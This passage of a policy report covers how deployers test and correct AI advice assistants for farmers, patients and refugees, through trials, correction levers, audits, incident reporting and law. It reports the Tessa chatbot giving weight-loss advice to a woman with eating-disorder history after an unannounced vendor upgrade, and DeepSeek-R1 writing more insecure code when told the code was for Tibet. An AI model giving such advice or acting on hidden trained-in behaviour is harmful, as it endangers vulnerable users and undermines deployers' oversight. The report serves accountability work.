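A follow-up call can reveal what happened after the conversation, which graders can't learn from a log. The best evidence that such calls are practical comes from Penda's clinics. In a 2025 trial, research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits to ask how they were, and lost touch with only 90 of 9,702 patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

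The trial accepted only patients who were willing and able to take such calls. A service whose callers borrow phones would reach fewer people, and those it missed might be the worst off. Two weeks is long enough to see whether a fever has gone, but a farmer may not know for months whether she planted at the right time.

The questions also have to cover more than whether people followed the advice. In a survey in Kenya, about seven in ten FarmerChat users said they had taken practical action on their farms because of it. This is encouraging if the advice was right, but the figure would also include a farmer who was wrongly told to spray ten times the proper dose and did so.

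One person's bad result does not prove that the AI's advice caused it, because some patients stay ill even after excellent care. Finding out how many would have stayed ill anyway requires following similar people who did not get the AI's help.

### What trials can and cannot detect

The Nairobi trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the AI. An independent panel of doctors judged whether each treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back still ill, needed emergency care, or had received an inappropriate prescription.

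Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. So the tool may have helped a little or made no difference. As in Nigeria, it clearly improved the notes. Doctors who read 2,000 of them rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when they were written with the AI.

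An average can hide both benefits and harms to individuals. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician who credits the AI with helping her catch a baby's possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She would otherwise have sent the child home. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most urgent warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and it was far too small to rule out rare disasters. There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths among all the patients, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. But finding no admissions or deaths caused by the AI among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,560, or up to 640 people a year in a service with a million patients a year. Agweyu and colleagues report that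 detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

These results also come from clinicians who could ignore the AI, and often did, so they are weak evidence about an assistant that speaks directly to a farmer or patient. The published results from Rwanda compare written answers, not patients' health. Digital Green is running randomised trials of FarmerChat with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux, but has not yet published results.

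### The four levels of evaluation

The Agency Fund, which supports nonprofits that build such tools, has worked with the Center for Global Development and the research organisation IDinsight to put most of these methods into one framework. The framework's four levels run from the quality of the model's answers to changes in people's lives.

| Level | Question | The least a deployer should do |
|---|---|---|
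| Model | Does the system perform as intended? | Have experts review answers to 30 to 50 test questions, with at least one safety measure and a pass mark |
| Product | Do people use it and come back? | Count first and repeated use, talk to users, and test improvements |
| User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | Combine a record of behaviour with a short survey, an outside check and an early warning of harm |
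| Impact | Does it improve people's lives? | Compare users with similar non-users in a large enough study of a fixed version, and record costs |

The levels are useful because success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Wu, the farmer who lost his sesame, would have counted as a loyal user for more than a year. The Nairobi assistant improved clinicians' notes without clearly improving patients' health.

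The framework's main weakness for finding errors is how little it requires. It requires "diverse" test questions but doesn't specify how many for each language, and it doesn't require a random sample of real conversations. A deployer could meet the minimum for the first level and still know almost nothing about its assistant's answers in Gikuyu.

IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* argues for adding process evaluations, which examine whether people are using the tool as its designers intended. In Rajasthan, such an evaluation could have shown within weeks that nurses were ignoring most of the assistant's requests for help.

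J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders not to demand impact trials too early. That makes sense for a pilot whose answers change every week. But an assistant can gain a million users while its deployer is still improving the product, so the number of people at risk should also help determine when stricter checks begin.

Many deployers also lack the staff to do this work. The Center for Global Development points to the cost of commercial software and the difficulty of hiring and keeping engineers. Even a well-staffed deployer needs at least one growing season for a trial of farm advice. The playbook recommends keeping the product unchanged during a trial, or testing only a few labelled versions. If reviewers find halfway through that the assistant is recommending a dangerous dose, the deployer should correct it anyway and record the date, so that researchers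 can analyse the answers before and after the change separately.

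## Who can change what the assistant says?

A reviewer who finds a dangerous dose in the assistant's answer usually can't correct it. Someone has to change the base model, the deployer's instructions, the document collection or the checks around them, and different organisations control these parts. The deployer puts its name on the service but may control only some of them.

### Seven levers

The table lists the deepest changes to the system first. The times are rough estimates for a deployer that has an engineer available and already knows what went wrong.

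| Lever | Who usually holds it | How fast it works | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the base model | Developer | Months, if the developer thinks the problem matters | A wrong passage in the deployer's documents |
| Choose another version of the model | Deployer or vendor, from those the developer offers | Minutes to switch, weeks to test | Wrong documents; the new version may also make new mistakes |
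| Edit the instructions | Deployer or vendor | Minutes to write, days to test | Gaps in what the model knows; it may also ignore an instruction |
| Edit the document collection | Deployer, sometimes with the ministry that wrote the documents | Hours for an obvious slip, weeks if experts disagree | Mishearing, mistranslation or a number that the synthetic voice misreads |
| Add a filter | Deployer or vendor | Days to weeks | Many believable errors, especially in languages the filter handles poorly |
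| Route the question to a human | Deployer | A day, if it has staff who can answer | A shortage of staff, or their own mistakes |
| Switch the assistant off | Deployer, vendor, developer, phone network or messaging platform | Minutes | Advice that people have already followed, or the lack of another adviser |

A developer with many millions of users has little reason to retrain its model because a farmers' helpline in Bihar gave bad advice. A deployer can sometimes do some training itself, as Digital Green did, but that required experts to review thousands of answers.

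Instructions are the easiest thing to change, so deployers may be tempted to use them to fix every problem. Telling the model to copy doses exactly from the documents could stop it from rounding them, but it would copy any wrong doses too. A new rule can also cause a new fault. In the Nepali health study, the limit on reply length cut most replies off mid-sentence.

Speech recognition, translation and the synthetic voice often come from separate suppliers. A deployer can replace these components and sometimes add a list of local crop names, but it can seldom repair them. Users, frontline workers and funders control none of the items in the table, though funders can refuse to pay for an assistant that nobody can correct.

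### A wrong dose in Bhojpuri

Suppose a woman in Bihar phones an advice line and asks in Bhojpuri, a language with tens of millions of speakers but little digital text, how much insecticide to mix for her aubergines. The label says 2 millilitres per litre of water, and the assistant tells her 20. The leaves scorch. She mentions this to a government farm adviser, who suspects the dose and calls the deployer's hotline. (The case is invented, and she has already been luckier than most.)

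The hotline worker finds the conversation from her phone number and the date. A Bhojpuri speaker then listens to the recording, while an engineer and an agronomist trace the figure back through the system until they find the first place where it is wrong.

| First place where 2 became 20 | Repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| The document | Correct the passage | Deployer, once an agronomist has checked the label |
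| The model's English answer | Tighten the instructions or change the model | Deployer or vendor |
| The Bhojpuri translation | Change the translation software, or copy numbers across without translating them | Vendor |
| The spoken answer only | Change the synthetic voice, or spell numbers out as words | Vendor |

In this case the fault is in the document. Someone scanned an old manual, and the software that turned the scan into text missed a decimal point, so "2.0" became "20". The agronomist corrects the dose, then checks all the other doses in the manual, because the software may have missed other decimal points.

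The full repair takes nine days because the agronomist is travelling and the vendor reloads the documents only once a week. If ten farmers a day ask about this insecticide, 90 more would hear the wrong dose in that time. The deployer can limit that number to about ten by blocking answers about the product on the first day and sending those callers to a human adviser. The adviser would get ten extra calls a day for just over a week.

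Before lifting the block, someone has to phone the line, ask in Bhojpuri and listen to the answer. Reading the corrected English is not enough. One good call is not enough either, because if a fault still spoiled 5% of the answers, even 20 test calls would miss it more than a third of the time.

The farmers who have already called still have the old advice. If the wrong dose was in the system for six weeks before the complaint, about 420 farmers heard it. Some have sprayed, but others may not have yet, so a recorded message in Bhojpuri could save part of their crop. The deployer can find their numbers by searching for every conversation that used the faulty passage. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't find the first 120 farmers.

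### The chatbot that began to write its own answers

The deployer in the Bhojpuri example at least knows what software it is running, whereas the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, says it didn't know.

NEDA funded university researchers to build Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Tessa ran on software from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, and could give only replies that people had written in advance. It led women through eight conversations on subjects such as body image and exercise.

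Prewritten replies could still go badly wrong. When Tessa asked one woman what made her feel good about herself, she wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports this exchange, which the researchers found because seven of them were reading the conversations every month. They could also rewrite Tessa's replies without asking the company. After several months of changes, they read another 26,305 lines of users' comments and found only minor errors.

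The reading took them no more than 60 hours over six months. Each reviewer got through 4,000 to 5,000 lines in about two hours, which is less than two seconds a line. They could probably go that fast because Tessa's side of the conversation consisted largely of the same few hundred messages. (*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since it used an AI algorithm to judge whether a comment was positive or negative. But the algorithm only chose between replies, and did not write them.)

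NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass added generative AI to all its products, according to Futurism's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. This allowed Tessa to compose answers that nobody had checked.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, tried Tessa in May 2023 after hearing that NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting the chatbot. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. She posted about it on social media and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving them, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

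NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Michiel Rauws, who ran Cass, replied that the new feature was part of a "systems upgrade" that NEDA's contract covered. He also said Tessa had performed well in most cases and had encouraged people to consult their doctors. Both accounts could be true, since a contract can allow upgrades without requiring the vendor to announce them.

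They disagree about the earlier warnings too. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws said it came from the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original research, denied that her team had written it. Rauws said NEDA had also reported a bad answer from the generative feature early in 2023. Thompson said she didn't know what he was referring to. If he is right, someone at NEDA saw evidence of the change months before Maxwell did, but may not have recognised that a machine had written the answer.

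The two people known to have reported the problem both worked in the eating disorder field. To most people, advice to eat fewer calories sounds sensible, and someone with an eating disorder might welcome it. Thompson told Gizmodo that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had not seen such answers before. That number includes people who used Tessa before the upgrade, so it isn't a count of those who received generated advice. NEDA may also have missed earlier bad advice, so Maxwell was not necessarily the first to receive it.

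NEDA's one means of control was to switch the assistant off, which it did quickly. But it had decided to close a helpline that tens of thousands of people contacted each year. Deciding to switch off a bad assistant is much easier for a deployer that has kept another way for users to get help.

### Was Tessa once a chatbot for refugees?

*Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a study for the digital rights group Access Now, traces Tessa to Karim, a chatbot for Syrian refugees in Lebanon that X2AI launched in 2016. According to Coppi, X2AI renamed itself Cass and renamed Karim Tessa, and NEDA then adopted the chatbot.

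The dates don't fit, because X2AI became Cass in August 2022, when Tessa had been on NEDA's website for six months. Chan and colleagues had been studying Tessa under that name since 2019. They describe its content as an adaptation of Student Bodies, an online programme for preventing eating disorders, and do not mention Karim.

Coppi's source for Tessa's design doesn't support the link either. *Development and usability testing of a chatbot to promote mental health services*, by Shah, DePietro and colleagues, describes a chatbot called Alex, which encourages people with eating disorders to seek treatment. A Brazilian trial of another body-image chatbot lists Tessa and Alex separately.

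The confusion may have come from the similar name of a third product, Tess, which was X2AI's general mental health chatbot and could be adapted by the company for each client. On the company's old website, the X2 Foundation says that the Syrian refugees in the Karim project received support "from Tess". Tessa used parts of the same platform, including the module that responded to people in crisis. So Karim and Tessa had the same maker and probably shared some software, but there is no good evidence that one became the other.

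The shared software is the more worrying connection because, if a vendor can upgrade all its products at once, one decision can change the answers that many charities give to very different people. The X2 Foundation also describes Zuri, a chatbot offering support for depression to 4,850 pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. It is unclear whether Zuri was still running in 2022, or whether it received the same upgrade as Tessa. A Kenyan mother who got a strange answer from Zuri would have been much less likely than Maxwell to get news coverage.

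### AI that nobody decided to buy

Coppi's wider argument does not depend on where Tessa came from. He interviewed 70 people in aid agencies, government, universities and business, and ran two workshops, to find out how AI enters aid organisations. An agency may buy, license or build a tool, or its staff may start using one without permission. A supplier may also update a product the agency already has to add AI.

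Purchasing rules work best before an agency signs a contract, when it can demand an outside audit or a limit on what the vendor does with data. When an update arrives later, the agency can study the changes and warn its staff, move sensitive data elsewhere, or refuse the update and risk losing the service. Even the most influential agencies told Coppi that they were uneasy about upgrades that went beyond the original deal, often because of their contracts and confidentiality agreements.

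Agencies' methods for spotting AI are basic. Most search a product's description for certain keywords, and they check requests from the refugee protection team more closely than those from an administrative office. These checks would miss an AI feature added a year later. None of the organisations Coppi consulted had an official procedure for buying AI systems. Some people with purchasing experience said that products falsely advertised as AI were more common than products with hidden AI.

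Vota (2026), in *Our Current Procurement Systems Buy Trucks, Not AI Software*, reads Coppi's study as finding that AI most often enters aid agencies through supplier updates. Coppi describes updates as a major route, but he didn't count how many systems arrived by each route, and 70 interviews could not establish which was most common. His definition of AI also includes office software that aid recipients never deal with. The study is good evidence that agencies often lack control over updates, but it does not show how many assistants have changed as Tessa did. Some interviewees thought AI had caused no concrete harm in aid work, while others said nobody was systematically tracking harm.

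When staff use their own AI accounts, their employer cannot edit the assistant's instructions or review a log of its answers. In a survey of 2,500 aid workers, 93% had tried AI tools but only 8% said their organisations had widely adopted them, and 69% relied on commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude. People interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so 93% may be too high. If an aid worker asks a chatbot on her own phone about a refugee's legal deadline and passes on the answer, the refugee may think it came from the agency.

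### When the model underneath changes

A deployer's assistant can also change when the developer updates the base model. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on identical tasks. Vota reports that GPT-4's accuracy on one mathematics task fell from 84% to 51%.

The task was to decide whether a number was prime. The first version of the test used only primes, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model could get full marks by always answering yes. A large fall in the score might therefore mean only that the model had switched its usual guess from yes to no. The researchers then added an equal number of non-primes, so that a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The figures of 84% and 51% come from this fairer test.

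The objection matters if the question is whether GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, but it is less reassuring to a deployer. If a model became more likely to answer yes when farmers asked whether two pesticides were safe to mix, some of them could be hurt, even if it was as good at chemistry as before.

Those versions of GPT-4 are now out of date, and a deployer can avoid such unannounced changes. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to fixed versions of their models and publish retirement dates for old ones. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice. In 2025 OpenAI gave users of a preview version of GPT-4.5 three months' notice. But the deployer or its vendor has to request a fixed version, because some model names always point to the latest one. An aid worker using an ordinary chatbot account may not be able to do this.

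Three months can be shorter than a growing season, so a trial of farm advice could outlast the model being tested. Each forced change of model also means testing again, at about $22,000 for eight languages if expert reviewers cost what they did in Rwanda. A deployer that had to change models every year would have to pay this each time or switch without knowing whether the Gikuyu answers had got worse.

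Keeping an old version as long as possible isn't necessarily safer, because users may miss out on improvements. The teams behind the AIEP farm assistants saw clear improvements in some African languages with newer models. A deployer could run both versions on its test questions and switch only the languages in which the new version's answers are at least as good. This requires the developer to keep both versions available for long enough.

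### WhatsApp can say no

ASHABot, the Lahore assistant and the IRC's aprendIA all reach their users through WhatsApp. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can stop any of them from answering, but it cannot correct a wrong dose in their answers.

In October 2025 Meta announced it would bar AI companies from offering their assistants through WhatsApp's service for businesses. It later proposed to let them stay for a fee. The European Commission objected that the fee was too high for competitors to survive, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore their access while it investigated (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue for disobeying. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid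 product for free. The full decision requires Meta to bring back the earlier terms, including free service messages, according to MLex's summary, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Companies elsewhere have less protection. On 4 December 2026 Meta gave Twin, a French start-up with a personal assistant on WhatsApp, 30 days to stop sending ordinary replies outside the European Economic Area, Türkiye and Brazil (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp*). The exemption does not cover India, Pakistan, Kenya or Nigeria, where many of the assistants described here operate.

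It is unclear whether the rule applies to charities. The version Meta announced in 2025 covered services whose main product was the AI itself and exempted businesses that used AI to help serve their customers. Meta decided which services belonged in each category. An airline chatbot that answers questions about lost luggage is clearly permitted. An AI mentor for teachers is harder to classify, because the AI is most of what the teacher gets.

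A charity that depends on WhatsApp could ask Meta for written confirmation that it may keep using the service. It should also prepare another channel, such as a phone line, and tell users about it in advance, because it may have no other way to reach them if it loses WhatsApp. A mobile operator could also cut off the phone line, but the same company is unlikely to close both.

The European order also has a narrow purpose, which is to protect AI companies from a dominant competitor. It gives no one a right to a correct answer, and users benefit only because they keep a choice of assistants.

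### When the people who maintain it leave

Every way of changing the assistant, except shutting it off, needs someone to do it. Aid cuts can remove those people while the assistant keeps answering. The cloud company still gets its monthly payment and the phone number still works, but no one is left to notice that a clinic has moved or that the government has banned a pesticide. When the developer eventually retires the model, the assistant may stop working.

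According to Coppi, the collapse of American aid in 2025 made agencies more dependent on technology companies because it left them with less money and fewer allies. The loss of funding also forced DEEP to close that year. A group of aid organisations had begun developing the platform after the 2015 Nepal earthquake to help analysts sort through information about crises. DEEP's operators announced its closure. An advice line that its deployer quietly neglects is more dangerous, because callers can't tell that nobody is maintaining it.

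Maintenance is hard to fund even in better times. Coppi's interviewees said that discussions inside agencies tended to stall when a digital project needed several years of planning or a large initial investment. A donor also has less to announce when an engineer spends a month replacing a retired model than when an assistant launches in eight languages.

A funder could require a closure plan before launch. The plan might set aside enough money to run the assistant for three months after the grant ends, name the person who will answer complaints during those months, and set a date on which the service shuts down unless someone has checked its documents. The automatic shutdown would sometimes remove a useful service from people who have nothing else. A deployer might reasonably let an assistant that gives planting advice run a little longer with a spoken warning, but should probably switch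 off one that gives advice on drug doses or asylum deadlines.

### Would a downloadable model give deployers more control?

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on machines they choose. The deployer can train it further and keep conversations away from the developer. The deployer can also keep the same version indefinitely, so the developer cannot change its answers by retiring it or updating it unannounced. Coppi concludes that the least risky approach is for agencies to develop their own systems, using open-source software and outside partners they trust. But he adds that most agencies will lack the money or skills to do this in the near future.

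The deployer takes on work that the developer used to do. It has to rent or buy powerful computers, keep them secure, and find an engineer when the system fails on a Sunday. Suppose that this costs $5,000 a month, and that a commercial model would cost one cent per question. Running its own model saves the deployer money only if it handles more than

5,000 ÷ 0.01 = 500,000 questions a month

The prices are invented, but India's Bharat-VISTAAR, which gets more than a million questions a month, would easily pass that threshold, while a charity advising a few thousand refugees would fall far short. Coppi mentions early joint projects in which building a tool cost about the same as paying for a commercial one, but he warns against generalising from them because the comparison leaves out organisations that could not afford the staff to build and protect their own system.

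An open model may also give worse answers. In *HealMed*, the open models did far worse than the leading commercial ones in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, though a deployer can test newer ones on its own questions. If a charity gained complete control over a model but the model didn't understand Zulu, its Zulu-speaking users would be worse off.

Downloading a model also doesn't reveal everything the developer trained into it. Coppi describes how the security company CrowdStrike tested computer code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. When CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of its code with severe security flaws rose by almost half, to 27.2%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of training the model to comply with Chinese rules. The tests involved only code, so they don't show that the model's medical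 or farm advice would change similarly. But an agency working in politically sensitive places could not have found the problem by testing the model only on neutral questions.

Sharing the work could make open-weight models practical for more deployers. The UN's computing centre has begun to offer UN agencies several ways to host AI systems and a protected environment for testing them. A similar service for charities could employ a few engineers to serve dozens of organisations, while each charity kept control of its own instructions and documents. The charities would depend on whoever ran the service, so they would need a contract that let them refuse an upgrade, return to the previous version and take their data elsewhere.

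For most small deployers, it is worth first asking a commercial vendor for a fixed version, notice of every change and the right to return to an earlier version. These terms would have given NEDA a chance to stop Tessa's new feature before anyone used it, without having to run a model itself. Someone at the charity would still have had to read the notice and test the new answers.

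## Can communities, auditors or the law force a correction?

A deployer that can correct its assistant may not do so, because the repair costs money or nobody senior thinks the error matters. Users could join together to press for a correction, an outside tester could publish the error, or a regulator or court could order a change. The best evidence on pressure from users comes from health clinics in Uganda, where researchers have twice tested whether villagers can push staff to do better.

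### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

The earlier trial, published as *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009), covered 50 rural clinics. At half of them, local organisations gave villagers a report card on their clinic, helped them decide what to demand, and then brought them together with the staff to agree on a plan. Deaths of children under five fell by 33% and outpatient visits rose by 20%, relative to the other clinics. *Social Accountability* (Fox, 2015), a review of 25 evaluations of such schemes, reports that communities also dissolved and re-elected more than a third of the local committees meant to oversee the clinics.

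The result was so striking that Raffler, Posner and Parkerson copied the design as closely as they could in a much larger trial, reported in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (2026). They followed 7,288 households for an average of 20 months after the meetings began.

| | Earlier trial | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 50 | 187 |
| Year the scheme began | 2004 | 2014 |
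| Deaths before age five in Uganda, per 1,000 births | 117 | 59 |
| Did villagers put more pressure on staff? | Yes | No |
| Did more people use the clinics? | Yes | No |
| Did care improve? | Yes | Slightly |
| Did fewer children die? | Yes, by a third | No detectable change |

Care improved by 0.07 standard deviations, about a third of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. Clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to run out of important drugs, and patients were 2.3 points more likely to say that staff had clearly explained the diagnosis. Patients' health did not measurably improve, but they became slightly more satisfied, perhaps because staff treated them better or because people like to be consulted.

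### Why did the later trial find so little?

Raffler and colleagues think the main reason is that Uganda had changed. In 2004 many sick children never saw a health worker, so a scheme that brought more of them to a clinic could save many lives. By 2014 child mortality had halved and the easiest gains had already been made. The later trial did reduce child deaths around the clinics where the most children had been dying. Trials of similar schemes in India, Indonesia, Tanzania and Sierra Leone roughly fit this pattern, but six results from five countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

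Chance is one of them, because a trial with 25 clinics on each side is more likely than a large one to produce an exaggerated result. But Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* that the earlier gains lasted for years with little further help. They also tested a cheaper version that encouraged villagers to take part without telling them how the staff were performing, and found that it had no effect on care or health.

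Villagers in the later trial also had no way to punish a bad clinic. They couldn't dismiss a nurse or cut her pay, and staff could plausibly blame the government for missing drugs and unfilled posts. Care improved nearly twice as much where local officials came to the meetings, perhaps because officials can discipline staff. But the researchers did not assign officials to meetings at random and had not planned this comparison.

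Bailey and Mujune (2022), in *Multi-level change strategies for health*, argue that the trial tested a weak version of citizen pressure. Bailey worked for GOAL Uganda, the charity that coordinated the scheme. According to their account, the trial's rules kept district officials out of the meetings, steered villagers towards cheap local fixes, and barred organisers from contacting communities between meetings. (This seems to conflict with the finding about officials, unless those who came were from the sub-counties, the level below the district.)

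After the trial, the same organisations helped 396 villagers from 98 clinic areas campaign for 18 months. The villagers recorded problems at several clinics, pooled the evidence and took it to the officials responsible. In 14 of the 18 districts, they chose to campaign about absent health workers. Officials kept or exceeded their promises in eight districts, in some cases by disciplining absent staff or finding more money. The result is promising, but there was no comparison group, and people who had helped run the campaigns judged their success.

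An AI assistant's users would find it harder to organise than these villagers did. People who share a clinic know one another and where to find the nurse, but callers to an advice line may never meet. They also can't see how the assistant performs for others. A deployer could give farmers' groups a report card showing, for example, that experts found 30 harmful answers in 300 in Gikuyu but six in 300 in Swahili. In Uganda, encouraging people to take part without that kind of information had no effect. Even with a report card, the farmers would need someone who could make the deployer respond.

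### Voice and teeth

Jonathan Fox, a political scientist, distinguishes "voice" from "teeth". Voice is what citizens say, and teeth are the state's capacity to respond, by punishing someone or fixing the cause of the problem. He argues that giving people information and hoping they will complain has a mixed record. Schemes do better when they also protect people who speak up and strengthen the officials who are supposed to act.

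A trial in India shows that weak penalties may sometimes be enough. Poor applicants for food ration cards usually heard nothing. Those who also filed an official request for information about their application consistently got their cards, and only paying a bribe was as effective. Officials who ignored these requests risked small fines and perhaps slower promotion. In Indonesia, the promise of a government audit cut the money missing from village road projects by about a third. Fox points out that auditors there rarely punished anyone. The officials mainly feared what their neighbours would do when the findings were read out in the village.

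Both cases combine outside pressure with a rule or institution that officials could not ignore. But Fox sorted the evaluations after their results were known, which makes it easier to find a pattern, and he acknowledges that the successes do not prove the pattern holds generally. The Ugandan trial, published after his review, fits his argument well.

Fox also warns that complaining can be dangerous. Indian media have reported the murder of at least 50 people who had filed information requests. An AI assistant's users are unlikely to face violence, but some may fear losing aid. An organisation could complain on their behalf without naming them.

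### Who gets to test the assistant?

Outsiders who speak the users' languages can find errors that the deployer has missed. The translators who found that an assistant was sending Iranian refugees to their embassy had no help from the developer. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows that local experts often contribute to tests without controlling them.

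In 2025 several governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing websites. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated material into Swahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and ran Kenya's tasks on the models. There is no record that Kenya ran any models itself. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so the people best able to spot the graders' mistakes had little control over the graders.

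Poverty doesn't fully explain this division of labour, because Canada's role was similar to Kenya's. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Still, nothing in the published record suggests that Kenya could repeat the test alone next year on a new model.

Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African projects, including the two joint exercises that involved Kenya. African researchers were highly independent in only two of the 12. In one, Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of foundation-funded computing on powerful chips. In the other, a South African team tested how well software recognises the sentiment of a text, using its own university's machines, some rented computing and volunteers. Four other African-led projects relied on temporary free credits from technology companies, and one had to combine credits from five sources.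 The link between control and independence is partly a matter of definition, since the study counts the ability to repeat a test as part of independence.

Most of these projects tested models or software, but testing a finished advice line needs far less equipment. A farmers' cooperative could give ten members a list of questions from an agronomist and ask them to phone from their fields and record the answers. If each member made 30 calls, the cooperative would have 300 answers and would pay only for the calls, the agronomist's time and the members' time. It wouldn't know whether a wrong dose came from the document or the translation, but it could prove that callers were hearing it.

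A formal audit can go further, because an auditor with access to the logs and documents can trace errors and check questions that real users asked. But the deployer usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides how much to reveal. An audit puts real pressure on the deployer only if the auditor can publish the results without the deployer's permission and somebody else, such as a funder, has promised to act on them.

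### Incident databases and flaw reports

Public databases of AI failures could in principle warn other deployers. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, relies mostly on news reports that people submit, and it includes Tessa's dieting advice. The OECD's monitor scans the news automatically for cases, and it includes the Chinese farmer's lost sesame.

Both were unusual cases that journalists had already found. No newspaper will report that an advice line gave 40 Gikuyu speakers the wrong planting date, so the databases will contain few reports of ordinary errors from poor countries, and fewer still in languages that the international press doesn't cover. If a ministry searches the databases before buying an assistant and finds nothing about its farmers' language, it should not conclude that the assistant works in that language.

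Aviation has a better model. Since 1976 the American space agency NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots about their own mistakes and near misses. NASA can't punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Deployers could report their assistants' errors on similar terms, including those their reviewers caught before anyone was hurt. They would need to trust funders not to treat a long list of reports as evidence of a bad assistant.

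Someone who finds a fault in the base model can also report it to the developer. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security holes, but these schemes are poorly suited to reports of bad advice. When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, it excluded reports of wrong or harmful answers and sent people to a separate feedback form. Researchers who probe models more aggressively may lose their accounts or face legal threats, so some have asked developers for a written promise of protection.

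*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that would pass the reports to every affected developer. This could work well for a charity that finds its assistant confuses two Swahili crop names, because competing models may share the mistake. It would not correct a wrong dose in the charity's own documents or oblige a developer to fix anything. A farmer who has never heard of the developer would also need help to use it.

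### Three users with the same problem

The law can require a deployer to act, but how far depends on who the deployer is and where it is based. Suppose three people get wrong answers from similar assistants. An asylum seeker in Greece has ten days to appeal, but a charity's assistant tells her she has 30. A farmer in Kenya is advised by a local company's advice line to use ten times the right dose of pesticide. A refugee in a Kenyan camp gets the wrong payment date from an assistant run by a UN agency.

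| | Asylum seeker in Greece | Farmer in Kenya | Refugee served by the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to know that it is a machine | Yes, under the EU AI Act | Not under the EU Act, unless the deployer is based in the EU or her case falls within its reach in some other way | Depends on the agency's own rules |
| Right to a copy of the conversation | Yes, under EU data protection law | Yes, under Kenya's Data Protection Act | Depends on the agency's own rules |
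| Outside body that can order the deployer to act | Data protection authority, AI regulator or court, within their powers | Data protection commissioner or court, within their powers | None, unless the UN waives its immunity |
| Compensation for bad advice | Possible in court, but difficult | Possible in court, but difficult | Only if the UN agrees to consider a claim |

The asylum seeker in Greece seems to have the strongest position. Since August 2026 the EU AI Act has required systems that talk to people to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious. Anyone who thinks someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority, but giving a wrong deadline is not in itself a breach. The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that help public authorities examine asylum applications. A charity's information service would probably not count,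 even if she lost her appeal because of the wrong answer. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

The Act gives a little more power to organisations that build on someone else's model. They can complain to the Commission's AI Office if the developer has breached its duties, for instance by failing to supply the technical information they need. The charity could complain about such a breach, but not simply because the model got a Greek deadline wrong.

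EU data protection law lets the asylum seeker demand a copy of her stored conversation, normally within a month, and so prove what the assistant told her. She can also have false information about herself corrected, but this right doesn't cover a wrong deadline, because that isn't information about her. If the charity admits its error in writing, she might use the admission to ask for a late appeal, which could matter far more to her than money.

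Greece's data protection authority has acted on behalf of people in camps. In April 2024 it fined the migration ministry €175,000 over surveillance and entry systems there, mainly for inadequate risk assessments and poor cooperation. Civil society groups had raised the matter more than two years earlier. An asylum seeker with ten days to appeal can't wait that long, and she may not know the authority exists.

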